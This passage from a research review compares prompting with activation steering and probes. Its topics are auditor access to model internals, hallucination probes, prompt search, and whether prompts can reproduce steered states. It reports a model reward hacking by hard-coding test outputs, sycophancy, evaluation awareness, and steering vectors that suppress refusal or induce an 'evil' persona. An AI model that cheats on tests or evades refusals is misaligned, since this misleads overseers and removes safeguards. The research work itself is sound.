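Despite both risks, developers can give auditors more than text access without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For a probe, the server might return only the final scores, which would reveal far less than the activations. Designing an interface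 that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, and somebody would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

Auditors could also work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The companies still worry about auditors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that proposals under discussion in October 2026 included having lab employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

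### Do embedded evaluators get activations?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Employees who work on interpretability can read activations, so the pledges, taken literally, would include that access. The arrangements announced since then are narrower, and most don't mention activations.

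OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to an OpenAI list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, so anyone who held one could read every activation. But Apollo Research will be able to send queries to checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and METR, another evaluator, will sample from them. These descriptions suggest that both will get text rather than activations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

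Goodfire is the exception, since its researchers will analyse model internals. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says nobody has explained what Goodfire's "deep access" means.

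In May, Apollo Research asked that evaluators get activations by default when they had reason to suspect evaluation awareness. It also asked for endpoints that let them steer the model. Its own agreement with OpenAI covers reasoning traces and training data, and OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team couldn't check.

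Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could access.

### Reading a closed model's text with an open one

A customer without access to a closed model's activations can run the model's output through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. *Grounding Probes* calls the open model an observer. The observer processes a source text, a question and the finished response in a single pass, without generating text. The researchers average its activations over the response tokens at a middle layer, reduce the average to 512 numbers with PCA, and fit a logistic probe to predict whether the source fails to support some part of the response.

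The PCA reduction matters because, at the default settings, the full-size probes nearly memorised the training data. They scored between 0.786 and 0.851 on the RAGTruth test set, while the reduced probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894. Penalising large weights more heavily worked slightly better than PCA, so the benefit comes from constraining the probe, not from PCA itself.

The researchers trained one probe on responses from six models and tested it on each. They compared the probe with LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads the text and marks unsupported passages. The table gives AUROC with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer.

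| Model that wrote the response | Responses with hallucinations | Observer probe | LettuceDetect | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.931 |

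The two closed models are at the top, and the probe can score their responses as easily as the other models'. Leaving a model out of the training data seems to reduce performance by no more than about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make subtler mistakes. The probe was also weakest on the closed models, which hallucinated least. Its F1 was only about 0.40 on each of them at the default threshold, so users would need to set a new one.

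Probing the observer worked much better than prompting it. When the researchers prompted each of the four observers to judge whether a response contained unsupported claims, AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They used only one, untuned prompt, and a score below 0.5 suggests that it suited at least one model badly. A better prompt could narrow the gap considerably.

Results on HaluEval, with no further training, were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. These are much better than the near-chance transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD that Dubanowska and colleagues found, although the test data differ. Response length may explain some of the success on question answering. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712, and HaluEval's false answers might also differ in length from its correct ones.

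An observer model can check a closed model's answer against a source because it reads both texts. If a leaflet gives a dose of 50 mg and the closed model writes 500 mg, the observer's activations can encode the conflict. But a probe on those activations can't distinguish whether the closed model misread the leaflet or represented the right dose and wrote the wrong one anyway, because the observer receives the same text in both cases. The probe can therefore test whether the source supports the answer, but not whether the closed model was honest. It also can't predict an error before the response exists or steer the closed model away from one.

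Without a source, the observer would have to rely on what it learned in training, and a model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned more than the closed model it is checking. Even with a source, nobody knows how much accuracy is lost by probing the observer instead of the models that wrote the responses, because the study didn't run the same kind of probe on those models' activations.

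### Sending vectors instead of words

*Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers give customers slightly more control by letting them send vectors, like the ones Mrykhin and Malykh inserted, as part of a prompt. The provider would still return only text, and customers would see no weights, gradients or activations.

Yang and colleagues compared text prompts with vector prompts on a sentiment-classification task with Llama 3 8B. Automatically optimised text prompts improved with a little training data and then levelled off, while vector prompts kept improving as the data grew. They conclude that text is the bottleneck, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, one model and one method of optimising text.

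Yang and colleagues also found the vectors using gradients, which customers of a closed model wouldn't have. A customer would need to find good values for 131,072 numbers (32 vectors of 4,096 each) by trying inputs and scoring outputs. They accept that such searches generally do worse than gradient-based training, and treat their own result as an upper limit.

A vector interface would not allow activation steering, since customers could change only the input and not the activations at a chosen layer. It also wouldn't help them detect hallucinations with a probe. Yang and colleagues argue that accepting vectors need not make the model much easier to copy, but providers might still worry that a safety filter that looks for harmful words in a prompt couldn't check vectors.

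## Can an optimised black-box prompt change behaviour as much as steering?

A customer who can only send text to a model can still use software to search for a better prompt. The search needs some test inputs, a way to write new prompts and a way to score the results, but it doesn't need access to the model's activations. A fair comparison with steering would use the best prompt that such a search can find. Some comparisons don't do this. Karvonen and Marks, for example, used four instructions that they wrote by hand.

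### How a prompt search works

Suppose a company wants its assistant to invent fewer facts. A search for a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) repeats four steps:

1. Propose several prompts. One might be "Answer accurately" and another "If you aren't sure of a name or date, say so".
2. Run the model on the same questions with each prompt.
3. Score the answers, which gives each prompt a number.
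4. Keep the prompts with the best scores, write new versions of them, and go back to step 2.

Methods differ mainly in how they write new versions of the prompt. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*. EvoPrompt imitates evolution by combining two good prompts or making small changes to one. ProTeGi uses a language model to criticise the current prompt based on its mistakes, then edits the prompt to address the criticism. Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) rewrites prompts with a small language model tuned on human feedback, so users don't need to build their own optimiser. GEPA, another method from 2025, uses a language model to analyse successes and failures and then revise the prompt.

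Any such search needs a final test on fresh questions, because the winning prompt may have scored highest by chance. Suppose 30 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 100 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score about 79%.

### Learning from a single number

ProTeGi and GEPA learn from individual mistakes, but a company may have only an overall figure, such as the share of users who complained last week. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) presents ReElicit, a method designed for this case.

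ReElicit first gives a language model the prompts tried so far and their scores, and the model lists a few properties that might matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the format of the answer. The model then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each property. ReElicit hides the scores at this stage so that the model can't just give high ratings to the prompts that did well. It repeats this process several times and keeps the set of properties that best predicts scores it has held back.

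These ratings represent each prompt as a short list of numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses them to predict the score of any other combination of ratings and the uncertainty of each prediction. ReElicit picks combinations with high predicted scores or high uncertainty, and the language model writes prompts to match. If the target is (0.9, 0.3) and the new prompt rates only (0.6, 0.3), the language model rewrites it to strengthen the first property. After testing the new prompts, ReElicit chooses the properties again and starts another round.

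Lin and colleagues limited each search to 30 prompts, with five at the start and five more in each of five rounds. On ten reasoning and knowledge tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, ReElicit matched or beat rival methods in 81% of comparisons. The gains varied a lot. ReElicit scored 76.8% on logical expressions, compared with 71.9% for the next best method, but tied with a rival at 83.3% on school mathematics.

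The reported figures are the best scores on the questions used in the search, so they are probably a little too high for every method. Lin and colleagues also didn't compare ReElicit with steering or test it on hallucination, bias or harm.

### What should the score measure?

An optimiser will exploit any gap between the score and what people want. Suppose an assistant gets 100 factual questions under three prompts:

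| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share without a false answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Decline when unsure | 55 | 5 | 40 | 95% | 50 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

A search that only minimises false answers will choose the third prompt, which is useless. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, the second prompt scores highest. The penalty for each wrong answer depends on how much harm an error would do. A penalty of three points might suit medical questions, and would give the three prompts scores of −20, 40 and 0, respectively.

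For bias, the test should compare decisions on matched cases, such as the same résumé under two names, and also check that the decisions are sensible. Some of Nguyen and Tan's fairness prompts brought the racial gap close to zero only because the model rejected almost everyone. For harm, the test needs dangerous requests that the model should refuse and innocent ones that it should answer, including some innocent ones that contain alarming words.

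Lin and colleagues warn that optimising a poorly specified metric can weaken safety, fairness or privacy in ways the metric doesn't measure. They recommend human review and separate tests of whatever the metric leaves out.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, searched for prompts that would make models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. The test offered two answers, and the sycophantic one was often labelled A. Some of the prompts the search selected just included the letter "b". Language models tend to repeat text that has already appeared, so these prompts improved the score by making answer B more likely, without making the model less sycophantic.

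### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared prompting with steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers from each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the model had to follow ten ordinary instructions while working the concept into each response. For example, it might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about something else.

A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

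- score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't make up for ignoring the instruction by mentioning the concept in every sentence.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. For prompting, they had a language model write a prompt from the concept's description. They put this prompt in front of the instruction and didn't search for a better one.

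| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (trained adapters) | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
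| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting doesn't act on a particular layer. Its scores differ between columns because each layer came with its own list of concepts.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was by far the best steering method. It uses gradients from the language model to train one direction that both detects a concept and produces it. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, where only prompting improved much. Linear probes were among the best detectors in AxBench but among the worst steering methods, as we'd expect if directions that detect a concept well often steer poorly.

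Each prompt was a single attempt, yet prompting still outperformed steering by a wide margin, so a search for better prompts could only have increased its lead. However, AxBench's tasks suit prompting. Its concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, many of which concern particular words or topics, and models are trained to write about what people ask for. An instruction to state someone's birthday correctly can't help a model that doesn't know it. AxBench also tests adding a behaviour, whereas safety work often means removing one.

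### Choosing better SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because a language model had labelled their features, and a wrong label guarantees a bad steering score.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They measured how much of each post activated a feature and looked for features that were active in most posts with a given tag and in few others. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

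With features chosen this way, steering on Gemma-2-9B scored roughly 0.6 on several forums, about the same as AxBench's LoRA baseline, compared with less than 0.2 for SAEs in the original test. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores rose too, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier concept than many in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen measured only whether the concept appeared in the answer, steering came close to prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions.

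The new method probably finds better labels. But AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep the concepts that match a feature best. Someone who wants to steer on medical caution can't switch to another concept just because the SAE has a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

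### Steering that imitates a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a successful prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the same response through the model with and without an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it can't reproduce this pattern.

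Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), adjusts the strength for each token:

- *h*′ = *h* + *α* · max(0, *h*·*w* + *b*) · *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector, *α* sets the overall strength, and *w* and *b* are learned weights that determine how strongly each token is steered. If *α* is 1 and *h*·*w* + *b* is 2, the method adds 2*v*. If *h*·*w* + *b* is −1, the activation doesn't change. Training adjusts all three so that the steered activations match those under the prompt, using only responses in which the prompt worked. Another version trains them to make those responses more likely instead of matching the activations.

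The next table shows AxBench scores on the layer-20 concepts. The four middle rows all use vectors trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One layer, same strength at every token | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, PSR | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All layers, same strength at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
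| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

PSR on all layers beat prompting on both models. On the smaller model, the concept appeared more reliably, but the answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. Adjusting the steering strength for each token helped less than steering every layer, and on one layer of the larger model it didn't help. Much of the improvement over difference in means seems to come from training the vector better.

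Implementation also matters a great deal. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues trained a vector to make the desired responses more likely, and it scored 0.001 and 0.024 on these concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte's version of much the same idea scored 0.504 and 0.633. A reader who saw only the AxBench results would have concluded that such vectors don't work.

The researchers also tested whether PSR could make three models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. They set its strength so that the answers were as coherent as those from prompting, then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, out of 100. On Llama 3.2 3B, PSR on all layers scored 92.5 and prompting scored 91.5. The scores were 96.4 and 95.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 83.9 and 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. A basic difference-in-means vector scored only 29 to 35.

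These tests push models towards the bad behaviour. Any model can invent facts when told to, so making one hallucinate is much easier than stopping it from hallucinating. The results show that steering can match a prompt's effect, but they provide little evidence about whether either method can prevent hallucinations.

Results were mixed on formatting instructions, such as how many sections an answer should have. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, with PSR trained to make successful responses more likely.

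| Model | Prompting | PSR on all layers | Prompting plus PSR on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

PSR lost to prompting on three of the four models, though only narrowly on Mistral. Some of the instructions contain a number, and one vector can't represent both "two sections" and "three sections". Without those containing numbers, PSR beat prompting on three models. According to a plain-language summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts, and isn't yet a drop-in replacement for prompting.

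The last column may be the most useful in practice, because someone with white-box access can use both methods together. Combining them worked better than either alone on every model, although it made the answers less coherent, by 6 points out of 100 for Mistral but only 0.2 for Gemma-2-9B.

PSR also needs a prompt that works at least some of the time. It can do better than that prompt on average because it learns only from the prompt's successes. But a prompt search might have raised the success rate too, and Heyman and Vandeputte didn't try one.

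### Sycophancy and hallucination

Saini and colleagues compared optimised prompts with a steering vector on three unwanted behaviours: sycophancy, false answers on TruthfulQA, and a preference for short-term rewards over better long-term ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

They also introduced two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, which use a model's internals to search for a prompt. Both start with a direction *v* for the unwanted behaviour. RESGA uses a difference in means, while SAEGA combines the 20 SAE features whose activity differs most between examples with and without the behaviour. The search then looks for a prompt that pushes the activation *e* at its last token away from *v*:

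- score = −(*e*·*v*) / ‖*e*‖

If *v* is (1, 0), a prompt with the activation (3, 4) scores −3/5 = −0.6, and one with (−3, 4) scores 0.6. A second term penalises text to which the model assigns a low probability. The search keeps 100 prompts of eight tokens each and runs for 1,000 rounds. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to identify tokens to replace.

The search therefore needs white-box access, but it produces an ordinary text prompt. A developer could run the search once and publish the prompt for customers who have no access to the model's activations.

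The next table shows the rate of unwanted answers, averaged over the three models. Lower is better, except for sycophancy, where Saini and colleagues consider 50% ideal.

| Method | Sycophancy | False answers | Short-term reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80.2% | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| Hand-written prompt | 74.2% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Steering vector | 71.2% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| ProTeGi | 60.8% | 44.5% | 37.0% |
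| RESGA | 54.4% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| SAEGA | 56.8% | 45.6% | 36.8% |

ProTeGi beat the steering vector on all three averages and in seven of the nine combinations of model and behaviour. It had GPT-4o write the criticisms and needed no access to the model's internals. Using those internals to guide the search helped only with sycophancy.

This result favours prompts, but not decisively. The steering vector was a simple difference in means at one late layer (the 25th of 32 in Llama), and Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that a better vector on more layers could have a much larger effect. The effect on false answers was also small. Even with ProTeGi, the models chose a false answer 44.5% of the time. On Qwen, a hand-written prompt beat every other method.

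The methods may not have been tested on the same TruthfulQA questions. Nearly all the scores in the first three rows fit a test of 138 questions (70 out of 138 is 50.72%, the steering vector's score on Llama). Nearly all the scores for the optimised prompts fit a test of 164 questions (77 out of 164 is 46.95%, SAEGA's score on Llama). Neither of these two scores is possible on a test of the other size. If the question sets did differ, gaps of a few points between methods mean very little.

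The problem with the letter "b" affects the sycophancy scores, and the 50% target makes it worse. RESGA and SAEGA came within one point of 50% on Llama and Qwen, a result Saini and colleagues call effective neutralisation. A model that ignored the question and picked letters at random would also score 50%. The test needs questions with a known right answer, where the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that random answers would score badly.

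### Cheating on coding tasks

A more recent comparison concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on coding problems with deliberately broken tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code. The model cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original versions with working tests.

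Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut the cheating rate to 2%. The best steering vector cut it to 0%, and the model then solved 82% of the original problems. Meek and colleagues trained this vector with gradients to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely.

They also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only when it goes past a threshold *τ* along the cheating direction:

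- *h*′ = *h* − max(0, *h*·*v* − *τ*) *v*

With a threshold of 2 and a vector of length one, capping lowers an activation's dot product with the vector from 5 to 2, but doesn't change an activation whose dot product is 1. Capping cut cheating to 3% or less without changing most activations.

On these problems, a good prompt worked nearly as well as steering, even though nobody had optimised it. The difference between 2% and 0% is two problems in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. Meek and colleagues report that adversarial prompts may undo most of the improvement, which matters more for a public chatbot than for a coding agent that only its owner instructs.

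A rule against cheating is also easier to follow than a rule against being wrong. The model can usually detect that it is writing the expected output into its code, but if it has learned a false date, it may have no sign that the date is wrong. This might be why prompts and steering both did so much better here than on TruthfulQA.

### Do larger models gain less from optimisation?

Zhou and colleagues tested the prompt optimisers EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO on two older large models, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were classifying film reviews and news stories, summarising conversations and simplifying sentences. Averaged over the three methods, scores rose by about 1% for DeepSeek V3 and by between 1% and 3% for Gemini, depending on the task. BPO made both models slightly worse at classifying news.

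Zhou and colleagues then ran EvoPrompt on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On film reviews, the relative gain in accuracy was 12% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 5.9% for the one with 72 billion. It was 1.1% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek V3's accuracy went from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more reviews classified correctly out of 500.

The optimised prompts help explain the pattern. For news stories, the search turned "Identify the category of the text" into versions that mentioned a "news article". That hint may help a small model, but a large one can probably recognise a news article without it.

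Prompts don't necessarily matter less in large models. In AxBench, the larger Gemma model followed prompts much better than the smaller one. If a large model already does what a plain prompt asks, optimising the prompt can add little, but the plain prompt may still work better than steering.

The trend also may not hold for safety failures. Classifying a news story requires understanding the task, which large models do well. But a model may understand a request perfectly and still be sycophantic, in which case a better prompt could help a lot. Zhou and colleagues tested no safety behaviours or reasoning models, and they stopped EvoPrompt and ProTeGi after only four rounds. I expect a large model's owner would gain more from improving the scoring and the test cases than from searching longer over synonyms.

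### Cost

A prompt that a person or a language model writes in one attempt takes the least work. Searching for a better one takes much more, because every candidate needs a full test. ReElicit tests 30 prompts on 250 to 500 questions each, which requires 7,500 to 15,000 answers from the target model, plus the calls that write and rate the prompts.

A steering vector can cost less than that to build. AxBench used 144 training examples per concept, at less than $0.00006 each, for a total of under one cent. Choosing the steering strength took another 70 short answers (14 strengths on five instructions). More elaborate methods need more computation or data. RESGA and SAEGA compute gradients for 100 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, and PSR needs successful prompted responses to learn from.

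Steering also adds less computation than a system prompt once the system is running. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so reading a 200-token system prompt takes about 3.2 trillion. PSR on all 32 layers adds roughly half a million operations per token, or about 260 million for a 500-token answer. The difference is smaller in practice, because a provider can process a system prompt once and reuse the stored result in later conversations. Steering also needs custom software and staff to maintain it, which will cost most companies more than a few hundred extra tokens.

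### Long conversations

Steering acts on every new token while it is switched on, whereas a prompt is text that the model reads at the start. As a conversation grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model attends to, and software that shortens old messages to save space may delete or distort it. Meek and colleagues therefore expect prompts to weaken over long tasks. They add that when many agents work together, some may receive contradictory instructions.

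This is plausible, but their own results suggest that a prompt's effect can last a long time. The runs used to build their vectors averaged about 80,000 tokens and went up to 120 turns. If the test runs were of similar length, the list of principles kept cheating down to 2% over tasks much longer than most conversations. Developers can also repeat important instructions. A direct test would measure the same behaviour after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, with a prompt, with steering and with neither.

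Steering can have the opposite problem and persist too much. A vector that makes a model more cautious about medical facts will also act when the model writes a poem, unless the developer limits when the vector applies, for example by capping.

### Inspecting the result

Anyone can read a prompt, spot a bad instruction and change it, and a customer can keep a record of every version. A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, but researchers can get some idea of its meaning by finding which tokens it makes more likely. For Meek and colleagues' difference-in-means vector, the tokens on the cheating side included "trick" and "disguise".

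The same technique produced nothing sensible for the vectors trained with gradients, including the most effective one. Optimised prompts can be just as hard to interpret. One of RESGA's prompts against sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher", and others mixed several languages with bits of code. Starting the search from a sensible sentence gave more readable results. For example, "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" became "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", which reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 69% to 56%.

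An unreadable prompt is also hard to check for side effects. Saini and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text with and without the prompts. They described the change as negligible, but Qwen's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by about 15%, from 10.88 to 12.48. The test also doesn't measure whether a prompt changes the political views a model expresses or its willingness to answer harmful requests, so optimised prompts need the same broad tests that Siu and colleagues ran on steering vectors.

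## Can any prompt reproduce the internal state that steering creates?

A prompt that scores as well as steering on a benchmark changes the model's output by a similar amount, but it may do so through quite different activations. Whether a prompt can do the same thing as a steering vector therefore depends on what has to match:

- Identical activations: a prompt produces exactly the same numbers as steering at every position.
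- Close activations: a prompt produces nearly the same numbers, so the later layers compute nearly the same result.
- The same behaviour: a prompt makes the model write the same text, or the same kind of text, whatever its activations are.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Identical activations at every position would guarantee the same output, but they aren't necessary for it, and even very different activations can have the same output. The proof doesn't settle whether a prompt can produce similar activations or the same behaviour, and these questions matter more to someone worried about what users can make a model do.

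### Why steering lands between prompts

A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. Mishra and colleagues ask whether the function that maps prompts to activations reaches the states that steering creates.

Suppose a model has three tokens, accepts prompts of one or two tokens, and has activations of two numbers. There are 3 + 9 = 12 possible prompts, so the last-token activations occupy at most 12 points in a plane. Steering adds a fixed vector to one of these points. The result lands exactly on another point only if the vector equals the difference between the two, and there are at most 12 × 11 = 132 such differences. The plane contains infinitely many vectors, so the probability that a randomly chosen one equals any of these differences is zero.

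A real model accepts vastly more prompts, but still a finite number, because its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite. Even without a length limit, prompts would be countable (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), and a countable set of points takes up no volume in activation space. Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between the points "holes".

This argument is nearly complete for a random vector. However, researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so a steering vector could in principle equal the difference between two prompts' activations. This certainly happens if each group of contrast examples contains just one prompt, because the difference in means is then exactly that difference. Adding the vector to the activation that was subtracted gives the other activation.

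To rule out such coincidences in larger sets, Mishra and colleagues extend a proof from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that different prompts produce different last-token activations with probability one. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model is built from sufficiently smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights will miss it with probability one. In the same way, *x*² − 4 is zero only at 2 and −2, which a random real number will miss with probability one. Finding one setting of the weights for which the activations differ rules out the first case.

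Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that ordinary training doesn't move the weights onto the thin set. Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered activation and a prompted one.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Mishra and colleagues prove three results:

- If the steering vector comes from a continuous random distribution, the probability that a steered activation equals the ordinary activation at any position in any prompt is zero.
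- The same holds for a difference in means, provided each group of contrast examples contains at least two prompts. The proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a group.
- If someone deliberately chooses a vector that makes a steered activation match a prompted one, and adds the same vector at the next position, the activations almost surely differ there.

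All three results assume smooth activation functions such as GELU in the feed-forward blocks, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps.

Mishra and colleagues say that the assumption about shared tokens holds for all practical contrast sets, but chat formats put the same tokens at the start of every prompt, and Davarmanesh and colleagues gave all their positive prompts for a concept the same prefix. The proof as written therefore doesn't cover many of the vectors people use with chat models. This is probably easy to repair, because the proof uses the assumption only to construct one setting of the weights without a match.

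A more basic limit is that the theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, while models round them. With 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has at most about 10^19,728 possible values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20,000 different prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some prompts must produce the same activation. The theorems therefore no longer rule out a prompt that reproduces a given steered state, although there may still be no such prompt, since prompted activations may all lie in a small region.

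In practice, matches seem to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts with the same activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover quantisation, but got similar experimental results from a Llama model quantised to 4 bits per weight.

### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used one vector to suppress refusal and another to give the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

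They first used SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, to try to work backwards from activations to a prompt. SIPIT tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 2 million comparisons, whereas there are 10^100 possible prompts of that length.

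SIPIT recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered answer. Steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt's activations without bringing them close to another prompt's.

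This test covers only prompts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. In Llama, the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

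The success rate may overstate how well prompts with many examples reproduced the steered behaviour, because the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. With 64 examples, Llama didn't refuse a request for a hacking program, but unlike the steered model, it described a social media program to promote a secure network.

In their clearest example of matching behaviour, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama 3.2 1B the text that its steered version had written and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations over the copied text still didn't match the steered ones. They point out that copying reveals nothing new, because the prompt already contains the answer. The test still shows that a model can write the same text from different internal states.

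### Identical is a very strict standard

The proof doesn't depend on the length of the steering vector. If we multiply a vector by one billionth and add it to an activation, the result is almost surely still a state that no prompt produces. But the model's answers would almost certainly stay the same, so the original prompt would reproduce the steered behaviour. Mishra and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it shows that a prompt can sometimes reproduce the behaviour even when no prompt can produce the state.

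They leave close matches to future work and accept that a text attack may succeed without resembling steering internally. However, they claim in one figure caption that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. Neither the theorem nor the copying test supports that claim.

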